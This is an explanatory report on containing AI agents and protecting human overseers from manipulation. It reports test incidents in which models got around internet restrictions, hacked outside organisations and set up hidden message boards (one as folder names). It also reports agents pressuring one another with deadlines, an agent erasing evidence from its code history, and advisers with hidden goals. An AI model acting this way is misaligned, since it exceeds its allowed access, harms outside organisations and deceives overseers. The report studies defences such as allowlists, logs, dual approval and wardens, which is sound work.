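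OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, were at first available only on its $100-a-month plan. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 on 2 December. Dots can browse, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, depending on which accounts the user connects. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that they will soon have their own email addresses. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, so a company that doesn't want them has to turn them off.

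A developer that restricted its agents to contacting a short list of approved recipients would probably lose customers to one that didn't. Meta also has a direct financial interest in what its agents do outside the chat, because it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale.

At this scale, people can't check every message. If Muse sent one message a day for each of its 2.5 million daily users (a quarter of 10 million), and a reviewer spent two minutes on each, Meta would need more than 10,000 full-time reviewers. Even if only one message in a million seriously misled somebody, that would happen two or three times a day.

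A connected agent can still have limits. US subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot notices that a television's price has dropped since the user bought it, but requests a refund only after the user approves. Meta is working with partners such as Shopify and Walmart on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how people's agents deal with businesses' agents. If orders and refunds were sent in a fixed format, agents would have less reason to write free text to shop staff.

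These measures mainly concern purchases, which customers already want to control because their own money is at stake. A misleading email may harm only the recipient, so developers have much less commercial reason to restrict it.

### Settings go wrong

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models mostly attacked computers rather than trying to persuade people, but the breaches show how a model can get internet access it was not supposed to have.

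Two of the companies blamed a mistake in the setup. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provides environments for such tests. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, and the models broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic didn't discover any of the three until late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

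Irregular also mistakenly gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a security flaw in another company's service, according to Meta's statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). When several developers rely on the same contractor, similar mistakes can affect all of them.

OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test machines had no direct internet access but could install software from a service inside the company, which was in effect an allowlist with one entry. The service could reach the internet, and by 26 May an agent had found a way to send requests through it. Agents also left notes for one another on the service, a use OpenAI had not planned. In July, while looking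 for answers to a test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

One of OpenAI's teams saw signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July didn't know how significant those signs were. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and tests resumed. By 8 July, agents had created a new board by writing their messages as folder names. OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, eight weeks after the first unintended internet access.

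The agents could also pressure one another. When one paused because it recognised that its target was a real outside service, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, the kind of deadline a fraudster might use on an employee. It may therefore matter to limit what agents can say to each other as well as their contact with people.

Engineers already know how to prevent many of these failures. In CRN's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, argues that physically disconnecting hacking tests from the internet "isn't optional anymore." A simpler precaution is to have each test machine try to reach an outside address before the run begins. That would probably have exposed Anthropic's open connection, though not OpenAI's indirect one. These precautions are a convincing answer for hacking tests,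 but they don't help with products like Muse, which need the internet to do their job.

### People who approve requests stop reading them

Anthropic measured approval fatigue while deciding whether an automated check should replace most of Claude Code's permission prompts. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a permission prompt appeared for a clearly dangerous command, though approving it wouldn't run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

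The automated check judged the same commands, and Anthropic's figures imply these totals:

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The check alone stopped 937 commands, or 89%. Adding the testers' refusals would have stopped only six more.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own code. A programmer working on a real project might be more careful. But in Anthropic's data on actual use, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the program to stop prompting them about shell commands, which are instructions typed directly to the computer.

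Also, the study was about commands, not persuasive messages, and a false claim that Tomas has approved something may be harder to catch than a dangerous command.

A sensible response is to ask people fewer, more important questions. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans it presented for approval. The higher rate suggests that people think about plans before answering, though it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since someone may reject a plan because they prefer another design. Ruth could approve a one-page plan that lists every permission the migration needs, and software could then block anything not on the list.

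Automated checks can handle routine decisions, but they make mistakes. The testing company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past Anthropic's check, and the improved check still missed 7% of them. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Limits have to hold in every deployment

A limit restrains only the systems that someone applies it to. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, retrain it and connect it to an email account. The developer can't monitor or recall that copy. AISI has already trained small, openly available models to be as persuasive as the leading ones. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to soon match the hacking abilities that its own showed in July.

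The hospital's allowlist can stop the hospital's own agent, but not a criminal's, from writing to the support worker at the database company.

To protect overseers, though, the limits don't have to hold everywhere. Ruth mainly needs protection from the agent her hospital runs, and the hospital controls its own network whichever model it uses. Open weights can even make containment easier, because the hospital could run the model on its own computers with no outside connection, whereas a model available only through its developer's servers needs one.

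Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face responded to the July breach with a Chinese model running on machines it controlled, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

This reply is much weaker for outsiders such as the support worker. Their best protection may come from the email, phone and payment companies that every sender depends on, since those companies can refuse suspicious new accounts without knowing which model is behind them. But an agent that one provider refuses can try another, so how well this protection works depends largely on the most careless provider.

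### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied a related problem long before AI agents existed. Suppose that a customer gives private financial records to a tax program written by somebody else. The program should return the result to the customer without passing the records to its owner. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run any program, even a misbehaving one, so that it can't leak data in this way. Lampson grouped the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

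- Storage, such as a file that the program writes and its owner reads later.
- Legitimate channels, which carry information that the owner is supposed to receive. The owner has to see the bill, for example, and the program could hide information in the amount.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. The program could make the computer alternately busy and idle, and another program could read the pattern from changes in the computer's speed.

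Under Lampson's rules, a confined program must not keep information from one use to the next, and any program it calls must be either trusted or confined as well. The customer decides beforehand what the program may put into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, and the operating system could slow the program down so that its speed reveals nothing.

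Lampson thought such a system was possible, but saw no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex one. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that closing the storage and legitimate channels would impose little burden, but closing the covert ones would slow computers unreasonably.

The message board that OpenAI's agents created was a storage channel, because their notes preserved information from one run to the next.

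When closing a channel is impractical, Lampson suggested limiting how much information it can carry. The email in the earlier example, at roughly 3,000 bits, would take 50 minutes to send through a hidden channel at one bit per second and 50 hours at one bit per minute. Such limits hinder the theft of large files but do little to stop a short signal such as "yes".

Confinement offers little protection against persuasion. Persuasion doesn't need a hidden signal or a receiver who knows where to look for one, because Ruth reads the agent's message openly. The rule that the customer decides the contents beforehand doesn't help either, because if Ruth already knew what a correct report would contain, she wouldn't need the agent to write one.

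### Can a program check whether another program is harmful?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, make a more sweeping claim, that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a checker could always determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
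3. The new program causes harm only if T eventually finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. The checker could therefore tell us whether T ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

They apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that the best we could achieve is a checker whose error rate is very small but not zero.

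The usual objection is that nobody needs to check every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers routinely predict what particular programs will do, and they could design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that developers could build AI systems entirely from operations with proven properties and require every run to end after a finite number of steps.

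Alfonseca and colleagues had considered restricted programs, but argued that such restrictions would be unworkable for a system meant to help with problems as complex as epidemics, poverty and climate change. CSER answers that even these problems don't require a system to run arbitrary programs. This objection defeats the claim that safety is mathematically impossible, but it doesn't show that today's language models are safe, because developers don't build them from operations with proven safety properties. CSER also accepts that the effects of complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice.

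The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious checker. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a system when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it to act otherwise. A checker could instead refuse everything it can't prove safe. It would block many harmless programs, but if its proofs were sound, no harmful program would get through. A firewall is simpler still, because it only compares an address with a list. It doesn't have to predict harm, so theorems about halting don't rule it out.

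### Who could enforce limits?

The organisation that runs an agent usually controls its accounts and network access, so it is in the best position to limit whom the agent contacts. The developer can build limits into a service that it hosts, but not into copies of an open-weight model that other people run. Governments could require either to set such limits, but so far the main texts on manipulation focus on what a model can do or what harm it causes, rather than on whom it may contact.

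Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets a manipulation threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google needs safeguards in place before it releases such a model externally. These could include limits on communication, but the framework doesn't require such limits.

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk. It dropped that category in the April 2025 version and said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

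The 2025 version tracked a risk only if the harm was severe and either sudden or impossible to remedy, among other criteria. Political persuasion fits these criteria poorly because it usually works gradually and much of its effect fades. A misled overseer's approval can fit them much better because it takes effect at once and may be impossible to undo. But dropping the persuasion category removed the threshold for both.

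The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the most capable models to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Its description of that risk mentions attempts to influence "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations, so it could cover some overseers. Signatories must reduce unacceptable risks but can largely choose how, and the code suggests measures such as filtering a model's outputs or releasing it in stages. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce such risks whether or not they sign.

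Article 5 of the same Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can fall on someone other than the person manipulated, so the ban could apply when a system manipulates an administrator into a decision that injures a patient. Like the other texts, Article 5 doesn't require a company to limit whom its agent may contact.

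The closest proposal came after Meta's disclosure, in an August letter from the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) that called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. These would apply to evaluations of the most advanced models, not to products such as Dots. A law could hardly specify the right list of contacts for every hospital and shop, but it could require each organisation to record which channels its agents have and who approved them.

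### What imperfect limits can still do

In one of the Anthropic incidents, Mythos 5 tried to publish a malicious software package in a public registry. It needed an account, which required an email address, and the email service required a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money for a number and failed each time. It then found a free email provider that the registry accepted, and published the package. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the registry's security software removed it.

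The sign-up checks didn't stop the model, but they made it take many extra steps. A live monitor could have noticed each failed attempt to get a phone number, which would have looked much stranger than a single upload. A tighter limit on new email accounts might have prevented the upload.

Because Anthropic had kept records of its test runs, it could go back through all of them after OpenAI's disclosure showed what to look for. It identified the three incidents within two days. Of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, six had led to break-ins, about one in 23,500. A random 5% sample would have had only about a 26% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 0.26).

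Records are much less useful if the agent can change them. When a reviewer publicly identified the malicious code in the AISI incident, the agent rewrote its code history to remove the evidence, according to Digital Health Insights' *An AI agent faked identities and doctored its own history* (2026). An organisation should therefore keep its logs where the agent has no permission to edit them.

A limit can also make people complacent. Anthropic and Irregular both believed the tests had no internet connection, and Anthropic now lists real-time monitoring among the precautions that could have revealed the mistake sooner.

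If somebody does read the logs, even a modest chance of catching each attempt makes a large difference. In the calculation for the box games, an agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt had a total chance of only about 5% when one refusal in five led to a shutdown. If poor records meant that only one refusal in fifty did, the total would be

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.34.

Better records could therefore make the agent about seven times less likely to succeed, even though the administrators are no better at resisting persuasion.

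## How can people be protected when messages still reach them?

Suppose the hospital's limits fail one evening, and Ruth gets a message, apparently from Tomas, asking for write access to the billing database. She needs a procedure that works even if she suspects nothing. Banks and computer security teams relied on such procedures long before language models existed. Most of the evidence for them comes from incidents and arithmetic, and each procedure blocks some kinds of deception but not others.

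### Checking who is asking

The simplest procedure is to call back. If Ruth rings Tomas on the number in the staff directory, she reaches the real Tomas, even if a fraudster can copy his voice perfectly. She doesn't have to judge whether a voice is genuine, which listeners do badly. But the number has to come from somewhere the sender can't change. If she uses a number or meeting link from the message, she may be talking to the fraudster again, as the Arup employee was on the video call.

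Calling back doesn't help when the request is genuine but based on false information. If the agent has convinced Tomas that all the tests passed, he will confirm the request in good faith. Ruth will learn more by asking what he has checked than by asking whether he approves. She also needs a rule for when he doesn't answer, because if she may then use her own judgement, a deceiver can avoid the check by writing when Tomas can't be reached.

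Sender authentication automates part of this job. The receiving mail server checks whether an email came from a machine authorised by the owner of the domain (the part of the address after the @) or carries the domain's digital signature. An email with a forged hospital address fails this check, but an attacker can pass it by registering a similar-looking domain or breaking into Tomas's account. An agent that opens a real email account under an invented name can also pass, because authentication connects an email to a domain and doesn't show whether the named person exists.

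The hospital can apply the same principle to approvals. If Tomas has to log in to approve the migration, and Ruth relies only on approvals recorded that way, the agent's claim that he has approved it has no effect. To get the approval, the agent would have to steal his login or persuade him.

### Two approvers

If two people must approve a request, a deceiver has to fool both. If each approver mistakenly approves 10% of deceptive requests and the approvers' errors are independent, both will approve 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1).

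Errors are often correlated, though. If each approver errs with probability *p* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

P(both err) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, this gives

0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

The second approver now prevents a little under half of the failures instead of nine-tenths, and would prevent none if the correlation were 1.

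The approvers don't have to talk to each other for this to happen. Suppose that two in every 11 deceptive requests contain an argument good enough to fool 55% of approvers, and that the other nine fool nobody. Each approver then errs on 10% of deceptive requests (2/11 × 0.55), and both err on 5.5% (2/11 × 0.55²). Both read the same argument, and whatever made it convincing to one probably made it convincing to the other.

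Giving the approvers different evidence should make their errors less correlated. One could read the agent's case while the other sees only the test log and the list of permissions. Choosing people with different jobs may also help, since a finance manager and a database administrator are likely to miss different things.

A second approver can make things worse if each approver assumes the other is doing the checking. If this raises each person's error rate to 20% and the correlation between their errors stays at 0.5, both will err 12% of the time (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16), which is more often than one careful approver would.

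Requiring two approvals also blocks more honest requests. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of them, independently of the other, the pair will refuse nearly 10%. It therefore makes sense to require two approvals only for actions that are hard to undo, which also limits approval fatigue.

Finally, the organisation has to know that the approvers are two real people. The AISI agent used a second account to endorse its own malicious code, so a rule that only counted accounts would have treated the endorsement as independent.

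### Keeping the conversation away from the decision

A hospital could let Tomas talk to the agent but not grant it access, and let Ruth grant access but never talk to the agent. The agent then can't flatter Ruth, build up trust with her over months, or answer each of her doubts as it arises. It also can't wear her down with repeated messages unless Tomas passes them all on.

This separation doesn't stop Tomas from believing a false fact and passing it on. A request form can help if it asks for things she can check, such as which table the agent needs, how long it needs it, and where to find the log. Tomas could check the agent's reason and then write it in his own words instead of pasting it in.

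Ruth also loses the chance to question the agent. In the simulated Google DeepMind project, the overseer discovered a false report by asking the agent a precise question. Tomas would have to ask such questions for her, or she could put them in writing and check the answers against the log.

### Deciding the criteria beforehand

The hospital could set its rule on Monday, before anyone makes a request. The agent would get write access for only an hour, and only after a log it can't edit shows that every listed test has passed. When the agent messages Ruth on Thursday about a day of lost invoices, she doesn't have to weigh its argument. The rule protects her from false urgency, appeals to sympathy and clever arguments for an exception.

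The rule also stops Ruth from granting an exception when there is a good case for one. The lost invoices in the story were real, and ignoring them costs the hospital money. If the hospital allows exceptions, it could send requests for them to a different person on the next working day, so that the agent can't get one by pressing Ruth harder.

Fixed criteria don't protect against false evidence that meets them. They also leave room for selective reporting, as in the example of the safety tests with 16 possible failure rates, unless the company sets both the method and the threshold before anybody sees the results.

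### A second model that watches the conversation

These procedures take time, and people who ask a chatbot for advice at home have no second approver. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether another AI model could help the person receiving the messages. The "warden" reads the conversation as it happens and can send the person private notes. It can't see the other model's hidden reasoning or block its messages, and the person makes the final decision.

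The researchers recruited 120 people online and gave about half of them a warden. Each person made four decisions with an AI adviser: which of two candidates to hire, what file access to give a coding agent, which business plan to choose, and which investment fund to pick. In two of these, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the person's whole home folder for a simple website project. The adviser was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older, weaker model.

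The researchers also ran 16,212 conversations in which a language model also played the person. The 14 simulated situations included a confined AI that asks its safety operator for internet access, and a researcher who presses a reviewer to release a model despite three unresolved safety findings. The table shows how often the adviser achieved its hidden goal, and how much less often conversations with an honest adviser ended in the right decision when a warden was present. The simulated figures come from the main comparison of conversations with and without a warden.

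| Who made the decision | Hidden goal met, no warden | Hidden goal met, with warden | Loss with an honest adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4% | 30.4% | 8.6 points |
| Simulated people | 34.7% | 12.3% | 14.8 points |

The 65.4% figure overstates how many people the adviser steered, because some would have picked the weaker candidate or the worse fund anyway. The difference between 65.4% and 30.4% is better evidence of the warden's effect, because who got a warden was random.

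The warden's effect on people varied by situation. It lowered the adviser's success by 45 points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the business plan, but by only 19 for hiring, a drop that was not statistically significant. Each group had only about 30 manipulative conversations per situation, so the study could easily miss a real effect of that size.

But hiring may have been harder for another reason. In the investment conversations, the warden could tell people to stick to their own correct calculation of expected returns. For the website, it could point out that the agent didn't need the whole home folder. In these cases it gave competent second advice as well as detecting manipulation. When two candidates both have strengths, there is less to correct, and the warden often mistook ordinary discussion of their merits for steering. It might therefore have done little for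 the analysts in the Anthropic trial, whose options were all defensible.

False alarms matter more when manipulation is rare. Suppose that one request in 100 is manipulative and that the human results carry over. Among 10,000 requests, the warden would prevent about 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones. If a spoiled decision costs as much as a bad one, the warden is worth having only when roughly a fifth of requests are manipulative, because

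8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 35.0) ≈ 0.20.

The harms are usually unequal, though. Many people whom the warden made wary of an honest coding agent still offered it a few specific files instead of a whole folder. That is a minor inconvenience and may be a good habit. Unnecessarily refusing to open a database during an emergency would be much worse.

### Labelling the tactics

In October 2026, Smith and colleagues tested an interface that labels manipulation inside the chat. Each of the 488 US-based participants chose a question to discuss, such as how to manage money. They then exchanged at least seven messages with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had instructions to steer them towards a harmful conclusion.

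After the agent's third reply, 238 participants, chosen at random, saw a notice saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. A small tag then marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click to see the phrase, the name of the tactic and the aim it might serve. The other 250 had the same agent without the labels.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants without labels moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's position, while those with labels moved 3.3 points. The labels didn't make people argue much. Participants who had them showed no resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the agent's motives in fewer than 5%. They may have discounted its advice without saying so.

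They also thought much worse of the agent's ethics than the other group did, but the two groups differed less in how willing they were to follow its advice. That matters for oversight because an overseer's approval has the same effect whatever she thinks of the agent.

The biggest limitation is that the labels came from the agent's own plans. The researchers made the agent plan its tactic before each reply and copied the labels from the plan, but a deceptive agent is unlikely to list its tactics honestly. When the researchers had a language model label 100 replies from the text alone, it barely agreed with two human annotators, scoring 0.01 to 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two humans scored only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other, so part of the difficulty is that people don't agree on what counts as a tactic.

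The experiment also had no honest agent, so it couldn't test whether a notice that a chatbot may be manipulative also makes people ignore good advice.

In early interviews with 12 people, most hardly used the first version's detailed panel beside the chat because it contained too much to read. Short tags next to the relevant message worked better.

### When the helper is wrong

Even with a warden, the manipulative adviser got what it wanted in 30.4% of its conversations with people. A warden can also make people less careful. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface that flags manipulation may implicitly reassure people that it's safe to keep talking to the manipulator. If Ruth assumes a request is fine because the warden hasn't flagged it, any manipulation the warden misses is more dangerous than it would have been without a warden.

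A misaligned helper would be worse, because it has a private channel to an overseer who has reason to trust it. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5. The agent could also try to influence the helper, which reads everything the agent writes. The adviser in the experiments couldn't see the warden's notes, and its published instructions didn't mention a warden, so the results don't show how well a warden would cope with an adviser that was trying to get past it.

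If the agent and the helper are copies of the same model, they may share the same faults, and the calculation for two approvers applies to them too. But the helper doesn't have to be as capable as the agent. In the simulations that compared stronger and weaker wardens, the adviser succeeded 13.5% of the time against a weak warden and 10.8% against one as strong as itself. An organisation could therefore use an older model from another developer, which would reduce the chance of shared faults with little loss of protection.

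It could also restrict what the helper may say, for example to a fixed warning, which would leave it little opportunity to manipulate anyone. But in the simulations, the adviser's success rate was 23 points higher when the warden could send only a general risk warning than when it could explain itself. It seems better to let the helper write freely but give it no power to approve anything. A faulty helper could then delay work or give bad advice, but it couldn't open the database by itself.

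### Getting a second opinion from the agent

These tools might not have helped the analysts who accepted an agent's arbitrary but honest preferences. According to KIberblick, the trial's researchers suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before offering their own.

Asking first should reduce anchoring, the tendency of the first suggestion in a discussion to pull later judgements towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect in 1974. KIberblick recommends noting down your own preference before writing the prompt. It's probably best to do this somewhere the agent can't read, since a model with access to your preference may simply give an answer that matches it.

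The trial didn't test either remedy, but it gives some reason for caution about this one. Most analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed.

Hearing both sides would help most when the agent is honest but has mentioned only one option. Turner suggests a standing instruction that makes the agent point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This takes little effort, but a deceptive agent could write a strong case for its favourite and a weak one for the alternative. A colleague or a different model could write the opposing case instead. Some questions, such as whether three tests failed, have a factual answer, so Ruth doesn't need to hear a case for each side.

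KIberblick also reports a recommendation that organisations identify which decisions need a person's own judgement and set aside time for it. Without that time, an analyst with a deadline will probably read the agent's two arguments and accept whichever option the agent has already coded.

### Laws that make AI systems identify themselves

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. PYMNTS's *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Put Financial Institutions on Compliance Front Line* (2026) reports that the Act's transparency rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026. They took effect more than a year before the Act's human oversight rules for stand-alone high-risk systems. Chen's *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots* (2026) gives the maximum fine as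 €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The Act also requires companies to mark AI-generated content. Chen says this duty also starts in August, while BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December 2026. The later date probably reflects extra time for systems already on the market.

In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that this includes AI-generated voices. Callers generally need the recipient's prior consent, and the message has to state who is responsible for the call. But the restrictions mainly protect mobile and home phones, so they might not cover a call to Ruth's desk. The ruling is also less secure since the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that federal trial courts don't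 have to follow the commission's reading of the law in civil cases.

Such laws should have the most effect on companies that want to obey them. A criminal who clones Tomas's voice is already committing fraud and won't be put off by a disclosure rule. An agent can also break the rule without its developer or user intending it. For example, a clear notice built into a company's chat window won't appear on an email that the agent sends from a new account under an invented name. In the AI Security Institute's tests, one instruction made even the most forthcoming models usually hide that they were AI.

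Disclosure also addresses only one kind of deception. It would help the support worker at the database company, who might otherwise assume that a hospital employee had written to him. It does almost nothing for Ruth, who already knows that the agent is an AI. Labels could make some frauds easier if people get used to them and assume that any message without one comes from a human.

The hospital can make disclosure more reliable by having its mail server add a notice to everything the agent sends from its official account, so that the support worker knows an AI wrote to him, whatever the agent puts in the message. He will still have to ring the hospital to find out whether Tomas approved the script.
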